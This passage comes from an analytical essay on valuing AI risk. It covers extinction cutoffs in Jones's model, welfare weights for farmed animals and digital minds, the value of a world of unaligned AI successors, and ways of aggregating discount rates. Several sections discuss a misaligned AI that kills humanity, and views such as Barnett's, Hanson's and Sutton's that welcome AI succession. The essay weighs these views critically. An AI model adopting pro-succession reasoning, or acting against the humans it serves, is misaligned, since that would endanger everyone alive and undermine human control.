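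The expected size of the future also depends on the other dangers humanity faces. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, openly adopts a total view, partly because it is the most favourable to people who want to prioritise preventing extinction, and argues that their estimates are still far too high. A future of 10 billion people for a million years contains 10 quadrillion years of life. But if humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect only about four more centuries, or 4 trillion years of life. Even the tiny chance of surviving a billion years in Bostrom's 2013 claim would require a risk below about two in a million per century.

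Thorstad applies background extinction risk to an estimate that a biosecurity programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. The cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the risk is 20% a century, but hardly changes if it is 1%.

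## Animals and digital minds in the welfare total

Every welfare total so far has counted only humans. Leaving out animals, or any other beings, is the same as giving their welfare a weight of zero, although no such weight appears among the model's inputs. Economists rarely discuss that choice. Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, searched 50 leading economics journals for papers on animal welfare, animal rights or speciesism (discrimination by species). They found 32, none of them in the top five journals, compared with 290 on meat.

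Omitting animals from Jones's model can be harmless. Suppose that farm animals' suffering always equals 10% of human welfare, with or without AI. Total welfare falls from 325 to 292.5 without AI and from 341.7 to 307.5 with it, and the cutoff is still 4.9%. The animals cancel out for the same reason that human population size does. Animals whose lives would be the same whatever happened to humanity also cancel out.

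A planner who leaves animals out relies on a forecast as well as a moral weight, because the planner must assume that the ratio of animal to human welfare is the same with AI as without it. That assumption is doubtful in the base case, where γ = 2 and a person's yearly utility can rise only from 6 to 7, while the number of animals raised to feed that person could rise by a much larger proportion.

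Growth has already greatly increased the number of farm animals. Farmers raise and kill more than 68 billion birds a year, according to *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture* (Kuruc and McFadden, 2023). That is roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has grown about two and a half times. Carlier and Treich cite United Nations figures for 2017 of about 30 billion farm animals alive at any moment, or four for every person, including 23 billion chickens. Growth could also shrink the number, for example if meat grown from cells became cheap.

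### Putting animals into the welfare function

An economist can let animals count only as far as people care about them, or can add the animals' own welfare to the total. Treich (2025), in *Animal Economics*, calls these the indirect and direct approaches. Like the VSL, the indirect approach takes a value from human choices. It has a similar weakness because, as Treich observes, people care about animals when they vote but not when they shop.

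People asked as citizens seem to favour the direct approach. Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions*, surveyed a representative sample of Swedes, and a clear majority gave answers implying that public decisions should count animal welfare for its own sake. Faunalytics' *Making Space For Animals In Conventional Welfare Economics* reports that the most common answer was to treat animal suffering much like human suffering, but that a closer analysis implied a lower weight and the estimates are probably not very accurate.

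Kuruc and McFadden went further and put a dollar value on the welfare of farmed animals. Their planner adds up human and animal utility, measured from a neutral level at which a life is neither better nor worse than not existing. They set this level at the utility of a person living on $1.90 a day, and assume that a factory-farmed animal has the utility of a person living on $1.00 a day. They give animal utility a weight of 1, so equally intense pain counts equally in a cow and a human.

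If the welfare total includes animals, the meat in an average American's diet costs society $122,837 a year, of which only $47 comes from climate damage. A serving of chicken costs society $325 and a serving of beef $56, because a chicken yields so little meat that each serving requires about six times as much animal life as a serving of beef.

These figures depend on the assumption that farmed animals' lives are worse than nothing. Kuruc and McFadden call it untestable but give four reasons for it:

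- People put down sick pets out of kindness, and a typical farmed animal is probably worse off than those pets.
- They would expect a year on $1.90 a day to be happier than a year as a farmed animal.
- If the animals' lives were good, a world of enormous factory farms and no people could be better than the present one, which they find absurd.
- In a survey, most students, philosophers, activists and even farmers judged that chickens raised in intensive indoor farms do not have lives worth living.

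If farmed lives are instead slightly better than nothing, the cost of meat becomes a benefit of similar size.

The dollar figure also depends on who receives the money. One year of a farmed animal's life lowers total welfare by about 0.8 units, which Kuruc and McFadden equate with $30,000 of extra world output shared among everyone. About $500 would make up for the same loss if it went to people living on $1.90 a day, because they gain much more from an extra dollar than people on average incomes do.

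Comparing the animals with humans directly gives a more troubling result. On Kuruc and McFadden's scale, an average person's year is worth about 1.9 units more than a neutral one. With four farmed animals per person, each 0.8 units below neutral, the animals subtract 3.2 units for every 1.9 that humans add. The world's total is then negative, so the planner would rank any outcome scored at zero, including extinction, above the world as it is.

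Few people would accept that, and there may be a way to resist it using Kuruc and McFadden's own method. They use their reaction to the factory-farm world as evidence that farmed animals have bad lives. Most people are at least as confident that the present world is better than no world. If such reactions can help settle whether the animals' lives are bad, they can also limit how bad we judge those lives to be, or how much weight we give them.

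### Weights across species

A weight on animal welfare combines a factual judgment about how intensely a chicken can feel with a moral judgment about whether equally intense feelings matter equally, whoever has them. Perhaps nobody can fully answer the factual question.

Rethink Priorities worked on the factual question by estimating welfare ranges, which measure how good or bad an animal's experiences can get compared with a human's. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, its researchers reviewed 90 traits across 11 species and put the range at about 52% of a human's for pigs and 33% for chickens. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes the method, which used thousands of random simulations that varied the theory of sentience (the capacity to feel) and the traits each species was assumed to have. The published number is the median result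 and assumes that the animal is sentient, so a user who doubts this has to lower the weight further. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* calls the numbers placeholders, though the best available.

Counting neurons gives much lower weights. Carlier and Treich report a neuron-based estimate by Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears that one year of human life is worth 344 years of mammal life or 10,700 years of fish life. Treich counts neurons in the forebrain and gets a weight of 2.2% for a pig, less than a twentieth of Rethink Priorities' figure. Carlier and Treich also quote the biologist Richard Dawkins, who suggested that a less intelligent species might need stronger pain to learn the same lesson. If he is right, counting neurons could get the order of species wrong as well as the size of the weights.

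Treich applied the neuron weights to a campaign in the Galápagos islands that killed at least 140,000 goats, 18,000 pigs and 1,000 donkeys to protect giant tortoises. He multiplied each animal's lost years by its weight, by a welfare score between 0 and 1, and by the value of a healthy human year. The total loss was more than €2.7 billion, compared with a project budget of $10.5 million. One pig's four lost years count for about €13,000, but would count for about €304,000 with Rethink Priorities' weight of 52%. Because the welfare score starts at 0, it also assumes that no animal's life is worse than not existing.

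The next table puts two of these weights into Jones's base case. It keeps Kuruc and McFadden's estimate of how bad a year of life is for a farmed animal, and compares an AI that ends animal farming with one that doubles the animals' suffering relative to human welfare.

| Weight on farmed animals | Their suffering as a share of human welfare | Cutoff if AI ends farming | Cutoff if AI doubles the share |
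|---|---|---|---|
| 1/344 (neurons, average mammal) | 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| 1/3 (welfare range, chicken) | 56% | 58% | Rejected at any risk |

A human-only model gives nearly the right answer if animals are weighted by neuron count, but if they are weighted by welfare range, the future of farming matters far more than the growth rate. Better biological evidence might narrow the gap between the two weights, but a planner would still have to decide whether to count equal suffering equally.

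Even a small weight on each wild animal can have a large effect on the welfare total, because there are so many of them. Treich puts the number of wild fish at about 200 trillion. If 10,700 fish years count as much as one human year, those fish count as much as about 19 billion people. Nobody knows whether a typical fish's life is good or bad, so if an AI economy changed the oceans, even the direction of the effect on the total would be unknown.

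### Why digital minds could dominate the total

In Jones's example, digital minds, unlike animals, might exist only if society adopts the AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could become very numerous and gain far more welfare than humans from the same resources.

The argument about numbers starts from how quickly software can be copied. Anyone with enough computers can copy it almost at once, while a human population takes decades to double. Digital minds could therefore reach numbers within years that a human population would take centuries to reach. They would also cost little to keep, since they need no food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life for the same energy, so a digital population as large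 as humanity would need less than 1% of the energy that keeps humanity alive.

Each digital mind might also benefit more than a human. Electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Human pleasure fades with repetition because it evolved to direct behaviour, not to make people happy. A designer could remove that limit in a digital mind. On theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants, a designer could create minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

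A digital mind's speed matters especially in Jones's model, where extra years of life raise the cutoff much more than extra consumption does. A mind that lived a thousand years in each calendar year would add a thousand years of utility in that year, if the planner counted time as the mind experienced it.

### The arithmetic of added welfare

Suppose the world with AI contains digital minds whose total welfare is some percentage of human welfare there, and the world without AI contains none. Extinction still counts as zero welfare.

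| Digital welfare, relative to human welfare with AI | Total with AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 324.6 | Just below zero |
| −1% | 338.3 | 3.9% |
| None (base case) | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| +1% | 345.1 | 5.8% |
| +10% | 375.8 | 14% |
| +100% | 683.3 | 52% |
| +1,000% | 3,758.3 | 91% |

If digital suffering equals 5% of human welfare, the welfare total is 324.6 with AI and 325 without it, so the planner rejects the AI even if it is perfectly safe. This small amount of suffering is enough because faster growth accounts for only 4.9% of human welfare in the AI world. If AI also halved the death rate, the planner would reject it only when digital suffering exceeded 29% of human welfare.

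Adding digital welfare equal to human welfare doubles the total and raises the cutoff to 52%. The planner would then accept up to a 52% chance of killing everyone alive, mostly to benefit beings who do not yet exist. The people who bear the risk gain exactly as much from the AI as they did when the cutoff was 4.9%.

These cutoffs are not estimates, because the percentage in the left-hand column is the product of four quantities that nobody has measured: the number of digital minds, the chance that they feel anything, how good their lives are and how much the planner thinks they matter. Only the pattern is informative. A human-only model gives a reliable cutoff only if digital welfare is almost exactly zero, since an error of one percentage point in digital welfare moves the cutoff by about one percentage point. Because digital welfare could be positive or negative, a modeller cannot call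 the 4.9% figure cautious or reckless.

The 52% cutoff also depends on the assumption that turning down this AI means never creating digital minds. If people would create an equally large digital population 50 years later anyway, the cutoff falls to 34%, because the AI then only brings digital welfare forward.

### Whether AI systems have welfare

Scientists look for sentience in animals by comparing their brains with human brains and watching how they avoid harm. Both methods are hard to apply to AI. A language model has no brain to compare, and because it learns from human text, it can write about pain whether or not it feels any.

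In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed the features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as signs of it. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that somebody creates one by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Many expected the digital population to match the welfare capacity of billions of humans within a decade of the first digital mind, but they disagreed about whether its welfare would be positive or negative. Specialists in digital minds may be more inclined than other scientists to take the possibility seriously, so the percentages are weak evidence. But if billions of digital minds did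 appear, Jones's cutoff would not be near 4.9% or any other value that a human-only model could give.

Commercial incentives could keep the number of conscious AI systems at zero. *Digital Minds*, a post on AI welfare research, says that systems that could be conscious may have little commercial value. But it adds that some influential AI researchers are trying to build systems with features that certain theories associate with consciousness, because they expect those features to make AI more capable.

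### Objections to counting digital minds

Someone with a person-affecting view can accept that digital minds would have welfare and still deny that this is a reason to create them. The cutoff then returns to 5.5%, the figure for counting only people alive now. Shulman and Bostrom also describe asymmetric views, which treat creating miserable lives as bad but creating happy ones as neutral. On such a view, digital minds can only lower the cutoff. The top two rows of the table still apply, but every row with positive digital welfare returns to the figure for a planner who ignores digital welfare.

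This answer works only before the minds exist. Once they exist, a person-affecting view has to count them like anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom infer that a simple utilitarian would then have to give all resources to the minds that benefit most, even if humans died out. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a moral reason not to create beings with such strong claims.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom do not distinguish two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A single digital mind may gain more from a resource than any person could, or a great many ordinary digital minds may outweigh people by their numbers. The difference matters to anyone who denies that small benefits to many can add up to outweigh a large loss to a few. Jones's planner adds up benefits in this way, so both kinds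 of mind raise the cutoff in the same way.

Robbins's objection to comparing two people's satisfaction applies to digital minds too. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving every mind's preferences equal weight, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Any other weighting requires judging which features of a mind make its preferences matter more.

A planner could also favour humans openly, as governments spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. They prefer a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to the digital minds that benefit most and 0.01% to humans. On the total view this is almost as good as giving those minds everything, and humans could still become far richer than they are now. The compromise depends on resources being divisible,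 so it does not help with Jones's decision, where humans alive today would bear the whole risk of extinction before any digital minds existed to share it.

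## What a world of AI successors without humans is worth

Jones's planner assigns zero value to everything after extinction. That may well be right if an asteroid kills everyone, but Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that an unaligned AI, one that does not share human preferences, would probably build its own civilisation. A planner then has to decide what that civilisation is worth.

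A planner might assign zero value to a world of AI successors without humans for any of three reasons. Nobody may be left, for example if the AI breaks down soon after the catastrophe. The AI systems may keep running but feel nothing, and so have no welfare to count. Or they may have welfare that the planner excludes on principle. Better evidence could change the planner's mind about whether the AI breaks down, and perhaps about whether it has feelings, but not about the principle. Readers who see only the zero can't tell which reason the modeller had.

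### Zero by definition

Growiec and Prettner leave the AI's welfare out on principle. They state a human-centric view of welfare in their introduction, and their planner acts on behalf of humankind. The planner adds up the discounted utility of human consumption, weighted by the chance that humans are still alive. In the scenario where the AI doesn't care about people, the AI maximises the discounted utility of some other good, such as paperclips. People lose the food and energy that keep them alive, so the planner's total falls to zero.

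The AI maximizes utility from paperclips with the same utility curve, time preference and resource limit that a benevolent AI would have in maximizing utility from human consumption. An AI running the same economy could therefore get as much utility from paperclips as a benevolent AI could produce for humans, but the planner counts only human utility.

The utility function describes what the AI pursues, so it doesn't show that paperclips are as good as people. Growiec and Prettner stress that an AI can pursue a goal that kills people without being conscious. But the zero value they give a world without humans would be the same even if the AI were conscious and enjoyed every paperclip, so no discovery about AI consciousness could change it.

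Their definition of doom also includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. When they calculate the acceptable risk of immediate misalignment, however, they assume that everyone dies. The difference in welfare between these outcomes could be large. In Jones's base case, people whose consumption stayed at today's level forever would keep 88% of the welfare of the good outcome, because with γ = 2 further growth adds little welfare. That figure ignores the loss of freedom, since welfare in the model depends only on consumption.

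### The arithmetic of w

Let w be the welfare of the successors' world, as a share of human welfare in the good outcome with AI. If δ is the risk of extinction, expected welfare with AI is U(with AI) × (1 − δ + wδ). Setting this equal to U(without AI) gives

cutoff = 4.9% / (1 − w)

If AI also halves the death rate, 29% replaces 4.9%.

| w | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, 10% growth and death rate halved |
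|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.4% | 15% |
| 0 (Jones) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 49% | Any risk |
| 1 | Any risk | Any risk |

In the growth-only column, once w passes about 0.95, the planner would adopt an AI that was certain to kill everyone, because the successors' world is then worth more than 325, the total for a human world without AI. With longer lives, the threshold falls to 0.71, because w is a share of the good outcome's value, which is then larger. If w is above 1, the planner prefers the catastrophe to the good outcome.

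Small values of w barely change the growth-only cutoff. Raising w from 0 to 0.25 adds less than two percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 39.

A gamble can help people see what a particular w means. Someone who would rather hand the world to the successors than take a 20% chance of an empty planet and an 80% chance of the good outcome sets w above 0.8.

A planner who is unsure of w can use its average. But if there is a 1% chance that the successors' world is worth 100 times the good outcome, and it is otherwise worth nothing, the average is 1 and the planner accepts any risk. Adding an equal chance of suffering on the same scale brings the average back to zero. The decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

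The earlier cutoff of 52%, for a good outcome with equal digital and human welfare, is based on the assumption that a catastrophe destroys the digital minds too. If the catastrophe kills only the people, the planner accepts any risk, because the digital minds alone are worth 341.7.

### AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson is among the writers who think people should welcome AI successors as their own offspring. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that humans are one kind of mind in a vast space of possible minds, and that AIs will explore the rest of it. He calls AIs "literally our descendants" and thinks natural selection favours instincts to support descendants, however strange. Hanson compares AIs to people who will one day settle in space. He thinks it might make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but that an evolved hostility towards one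 kind of descendant makes no sense before then.

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) accuses Hanson of failing to make a basic distinction. One relevant distinction is between genes and ideas. AIs could inherit human knowledge, but they would carry no human genes, so natural selection in the ordinary sense gives people no reason to favour them. Even if it did, Robbins's gap between what is and what ought to be would remain. Hanson's comparison of AIs to descendants also relies on partiality, because he asks people to welcome AIs as members of the family.

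Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession by AI or by technologically enhanced humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no common government or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton urges people to embrace succession "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

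If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, Jones's cutoff compares AI with a world without AI, which nobody can choose. But inevitability is not evidence about the value of w. Sutton himself told Patel that whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers is "our choice".

Patel objected that kinship would not be enough. Nazis were human, he said, and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton also wanted any change to be voluntary, so his position supports a peaceful succession, which is very different from the catastrophe in Jones's model that kills everyone.

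### Paperclips and profits

Barnett gives the most direct argument for a high w. On the total view, satisfying a preference can be good even if the being that has it isn't human. He imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work. In his view, a person's wish for a luxury watch is no worthier in itself than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and satisfying either could add to welfare. He expects most sophisticated minds to be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. He also doubts that real AIs would want anything as strange as paperclips, because developers train them largely on human data.

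Barnett also doesn't think that human control would lead to a much happier universe. Few people are total utilitarians, and many would rather preserve nature than fill it with happy minds. When people create other conscious beings, they mostly do so to use them, as in farming. He concludes that, on the total utilitarian view, making AI share human preferences is plausibly about neutral. That would put w near 1, where Jones's planner accepts any risk.

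Setting w near 1 treats a world of AI successors without humans as about as good as a world with humans. Having arguments on both sides doesn't justify this, because w could also be 5 or −1, so the conclusion is much less certain than a w near 1 implies.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks optimists picture AIs as children. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some equivalent of profit. Barnett replies that a profit-maximising AI could still be conscious. But its welfare would then be a by-product, which seems unlikely to match what a civilisation could achieve by aiming at good lives. Barnett answers that the human economy mostly doesn't aim at good lives for AIs either, so in both worlds the number of conscious AIs would depend on what is cheapest to produce. This answer is stronger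 for digital minds than for humans, whose welfare a human economy does serve to some extent.

By-products can also be bad. Farmers keep chickens in miserable conditions to save money, not because they want the birds to suffer. Successors indifferent to suffering might run enormous numbers of suffering minds for similar reasons, which would make w negative.

### If the AIs are persons

Evidence that AIs are conscious would raise w, but it would also change the good outcome, in which developers have made AI safe. *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that people should generally not design an AI to be safe and aligned if it has moral standing similar to a human's, because a person with proper self-respect will not always put human interests first. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if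 AIs merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating the AIs. Sutton has called it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

Suppose w is 0.5, but the AIs in the good outcome also suffer, by an amount equal to 3% of human welfare. The total in the good outcome falls from 341.7 to 331.4, and the cutoff is 4.0%, lower than if AIs felt nothing. Learning that AIs have welfare could therefore make a planner more cautious.

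### The people who would be killed

Adding up welfare treats people as replaceable. If an AI killed eight billion people and created as many equally happy minds, the total would not change. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that a nice person who woke up in an alien civilisation would not kill everyone there, even if they were strong enough to do so and the aliens' values differed from theirs. In his view, niceness includes responding directly to what others want. By that standard, killing people wrongs them, whatever the killers do with the world afterwards.

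Barnett agrees that extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than billions of people dying over several decades, which will happen without life-extending medicine. This comparison leaves out that killing people wrongs them in a way that dying of old age doesn't.

A planner could allow successors to make up for people who would have been born later, but not for people the AI kills. With a time preference of 2% and a birth rate of 1%, people alive now account for 225.6 of the 341.7 units in the good outcome. Successors could then replace at most the other 116.1 units, so w could not exceed 0.34. At that value, the cutoff would be 7.4%. This still counts only the welfare that the dead would have had. A right not to be killed doesn't fit into w, because someone with that right can object even when total welfare rises.

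### Partiality towards humanity

Hanson suspects that fear of AI successors is prejudice. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, or to pursue goals that leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, which leaves only favouritism towards one's own group to explain the fear. Carlsmith notes that the argument depends on those beliefs being false, since it is reasonable to fear AIs more if they are more likely to kill people.

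Barnett makes a similar charge against "human species preservationism", the view that the species' survival matters beyond the lives of individuals. Someone who holds this view might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions die early, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He calls the view speciesist because it denies that an AI civilisation could be equally valuable, even in principle.

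Jones's planner is not a preservationist in this sense. If AI would halve the death rate, the planner would delay it for 100 years only if waiting removed an extinction risk of about 25% or more. The planner counts the years of life people would lose during the delay and discounts the distant future.

People can also favour humanity without thinking that other beings matter less. Parents put their own children first and don't believe that other children are worthless. Growiec and Prettner's planner acts for humankind, much as a lawyer acts for a client. That is a good reason for the planner to maximise human welfare, but not for readers to treat human welfare as the whole value of each outcome. The comparison with parents weakens over time, because people living in 2500 would be strangers to everyone alive today.

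Partiality toward humans is a better reason for ignoring successors' happiness than for ignoring their suffering. Most people think a government may put its own citizens first, but few think it may cause unlimited suffering abroad. If only their suffering counts, successors could lower the cutoff but never raise it, as on the asymmetric views of digital minds.

### One number for two questions

Two planners can both set w at 0.5 for different reasons. One thinks there is a 50% chance that the successors would be conscious and would count their welfare fully if they were. The other is sure they would be conscious but gives their welfare half the weight of human welfare. Both accept a risk of up to 9.8%. If scientists proved that the successors would be conscious, the first planner would raise w to 1 and accept any risk, while the second would not change the cutoff. A modeller who reports only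 w hides how much of it depends on evidence.

Like Bostrom's 97%, a high cutoff compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it is not advice to go ahead. Suppose waiting ten years would make the AI completely safe. In the growth-only case, the delay would reduce welfare in the good outcome by about 1.6%. A planner with w = 0 should therefore wait if the risk is above 1.6%, and one with w = 0.9 should wait if it is above 16%, far below the 49% in the table. Waiting would also give researchers time to find out whether the successors could feel anything, which matters most to a planner who is relying on them to replace humanity.

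## Combining conflicting ethical views into one number

A planner may study every argument about γ, time preference or AI successors and still be unsure which values to use, and a government's advisers will usually disagree about them. Someone then has to combine several answers into one decision. Economists have studied this problem mostly for the discount rate.

### Weitzman's average

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked economists by email what real interest rate they would use to discount the benefits and costs of projects to limit global warming, and combined the 2,160 answers. They ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3%.

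Suppose only two economists had replied, one with a discount rate of 1% and the other with 7%. At 1%, $1,000 due in 100 years is worth $368 today, and at 7% it is worth 91 cents. The average of these two values is $184, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. Averaging the two rates instead gives 4%, which makes the $1,000 worth about $18 today.

Weitzman averaged the economists' discount factors, the numbers that convert future money into present money, rather than their discount rates. The combined rate then falls over time, although neither economist's rate does. For each additional year of delay, it is an average of the two rates, weighted by each economist's discount factor for that year. With rates of 1% and 7%, the weights are equal today, so the combined rate is 4%. After 10 years, the 7% economist's factor is much smaller than the other's, and the combined rate is 3.1%. After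 100 years, the 7% economist has almost no weight, and the combined rate is 1%.

Weitzman noticed that his 2,160 answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long tail on the right. (The name has nothing to do with utility curvature, γ.) For a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average discount factor at t years is

(1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

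and the rate at which this factor is shrinking in year t is

rate = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

The table uses a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%.

| Years from now | Rate in that year | Average rate until then | Value today of $1 million | Value at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 25 | 2.6% | 3.2% | $452,000 | $368,000 |
| 75 | 1.5% | 2.3% | $172,000 | $50,000 |
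| 200 | 0.7% | 1.5% | $48,000 | $335 |

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) defends the result by arguing that people with high discount rates have practically no interest in the distant future, so the method gives weight to those who do. It also mentions the phrase "dictatorship of the patient" for what happens in the very long run. This defence treats a high rate as the lack of an opinion, but an economist who thinks a government should spend very little on the year 2300 has an opinion about that year, and the average gives that opinion no weight.

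One respondent can also dominate the average. At a discount rate of −3%, a dollar due in 200 years is worth about $403 today. Averaged over 2,160 replies, that one answer adds 19 cents to the dollar's present value, while the fitted gamma curve gives a total of 3 to 5 cents. The curve excludes negative rates, and although excluding them is sensible, it is a decision about whose views count.

The same averaging can be applied to time preference in Jones's model. Take a patient planner whose time preference equals the birth rate and an impatient one whose time preference is four percentage points higher. For 10% growth, the patient planner's cutoff is 3.5% and the impatient planner's is 5.7%. Averaging their rates gives a cutoff of 5.5%, and averaging their discount factors gives 3.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the patient planner's cutoff is 52% and the impatient planner's is 15%.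 Averaging rates then gives 22%, and averaging discount factors gives 48%. Averaging discount factors stays closer to the patient planner's cutoff because that planner's total makes up 84% of the combined welfare without AI.

### Forecasts or moral views

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, noticed that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. Economists could have read "real interest rate" as a request for a market forecast, or they could have considered what people owe to later generations because the question was about climate change. Weitzman also encouraged off-the-cuff answers. Nobody knows which question each economist was answering, and the difference matters a great deal.

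If the economists were forecasting future interest rates, their errors partly cancel, and asking more of them makes the combined forecast better. The planner should still average discount factors over whatever uncertainty remains, but that uncertainty is much smaller than the spread of the answers. With n independent forecasters, the average rate over H years is roughly

mean − σ²H / (2n)

With 2,160 independent forecasters, the discount rate for 400 years is less than 0.01 percentage points below 4%. But economists learn from the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore also tried assuming that the 2,160 replies contain only as much information as 12 independent ones. Even then, the 400-year rate is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. The estimated damage from emitting a ton of carbon is $5.35 if the replies are treated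 as forecasts and $15.93 under gamma discounting.

If the economists were giving moral views, surveying another thousand would only measure their disagreement more precisely. Weitzman's steeply declining discount rate can then be defended as one way of sharing influence among people who disagree. Majority voting is another, and Freeman and Groom cite Geoffrey Heal's point that it would select the median rate, which stays the same at every date.

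They also describe a theoretical defence of Weitzman's rule in which the experts trade with each other, so that the impatient ones consume more now and the patient ones more later. The patient experts end up with most of the distant consumption, so their views set the discount rate for the distant future. This gives exactly Weitzman's average only if each expert's starting wealth is inversely proportional to their time preference. Someone with a time preference of 0.5% must begin four times as rich as someone with 2%. On this interpretation, the average gives patient economists more weight from the start, although it appears to count all economists equally.

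Most answers probably reflected both a moral view about discounting and a growth forecast, since the two have to be combined. Freeman and Groom recommend treating them separately, which again makes the discount rate decline more gradually.

The forecasting interpretation also has problems. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, showed that no standard discounted expected-utility social preference supports the rule in general. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, had already revised the rule by building uncertainty about future productivity into a growth model and giving more weight to outcomes in which people are poor. He thought this might significantly lower discount rates for the distant future, because people fear permanent economic disasters.

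### Plans that a group will not keep

A planner who uses a falling rate can't be sure that later planners will follow it. According to the table, the rate 200 years from now will be 0.7%. But if planners in that year survey economists with the same spread of opinion and average their answers in the same way, they will start again at 4% and may cancel projects that today's planner was counting on.

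Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this is a general problem. Their example is a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever gives the larger sum of their two utilities. Constantine multiplies utility by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience by 0.8. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8), or 19.5, and take the 10. Offered 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after, they compare 13 with 13.35 and choose to wait. When tomorrow comes, they switch to taking the 10, although neither person's preferences have changed.

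The couple could avoid reversals by agreeing on one constant rate, but a planner who uses a compromise rate may reject a project that everyone supports. Suppose a project pays $1 million now, costs $22.5 million in 50 years and pays $50 million in 100 years. The economist with a rate of 1% values it at $5.7 million today, and the economist with a rate of 7% values it at about $0.4 million, so both want it. At the compromise rate of 4%, its present value is −$1.1 million, so the planner turns it down.

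Jackson and Yariv showed that any group decision rule that respects unanimous preferences and never reverses itself, in their sense, must follow one member and ignore the others. Majority voting has a different flaw, since the group can prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters favoured the present as Constantine and Patience do, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

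Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that a group can keep to its plans without a dictator if its members' influence changes over time. Jackson and Yariv had assumed that the weights stay equal forever. Suppose Constantine and Patience start with equal weights. If their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8 a day later, the sums come out the same as they did the day before, so the couple waits as planned. The reply is correct, but it doesn't take the group very far from dictatorship, since Patience has 99% of the influence after ten days.

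Whether the weights should change is a moral question. Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters of 60 who inherit a fortune, which a planner divides equally. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still weights the sisters equally and looks only forward would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair to Bertha, so here the planner should keep to the original plan. Their other case is a country that discovers oil and decides in each generation how much to extract. Nobody present at the later decisions agreed to the earlier ones, and each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh. Millner and Heal offer this as a prediction and do not claim that it is right.

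Decisions about AI over several decades would be more like the oil case. A government whose advisers favor different discount rates might plan a long period of safety work before launching an AI, but later governments with equally divided advisers might launch it early. If the launch caused extinction, it could not be reversed.

### Planners who doubt themselves

The two members of Jackson and Yariv's couple disagree, and each is certain of their own view. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) proves that planners who accept that their moral judgments may change all agree on the discount rate for the very long run, however much they otherwise disagree.

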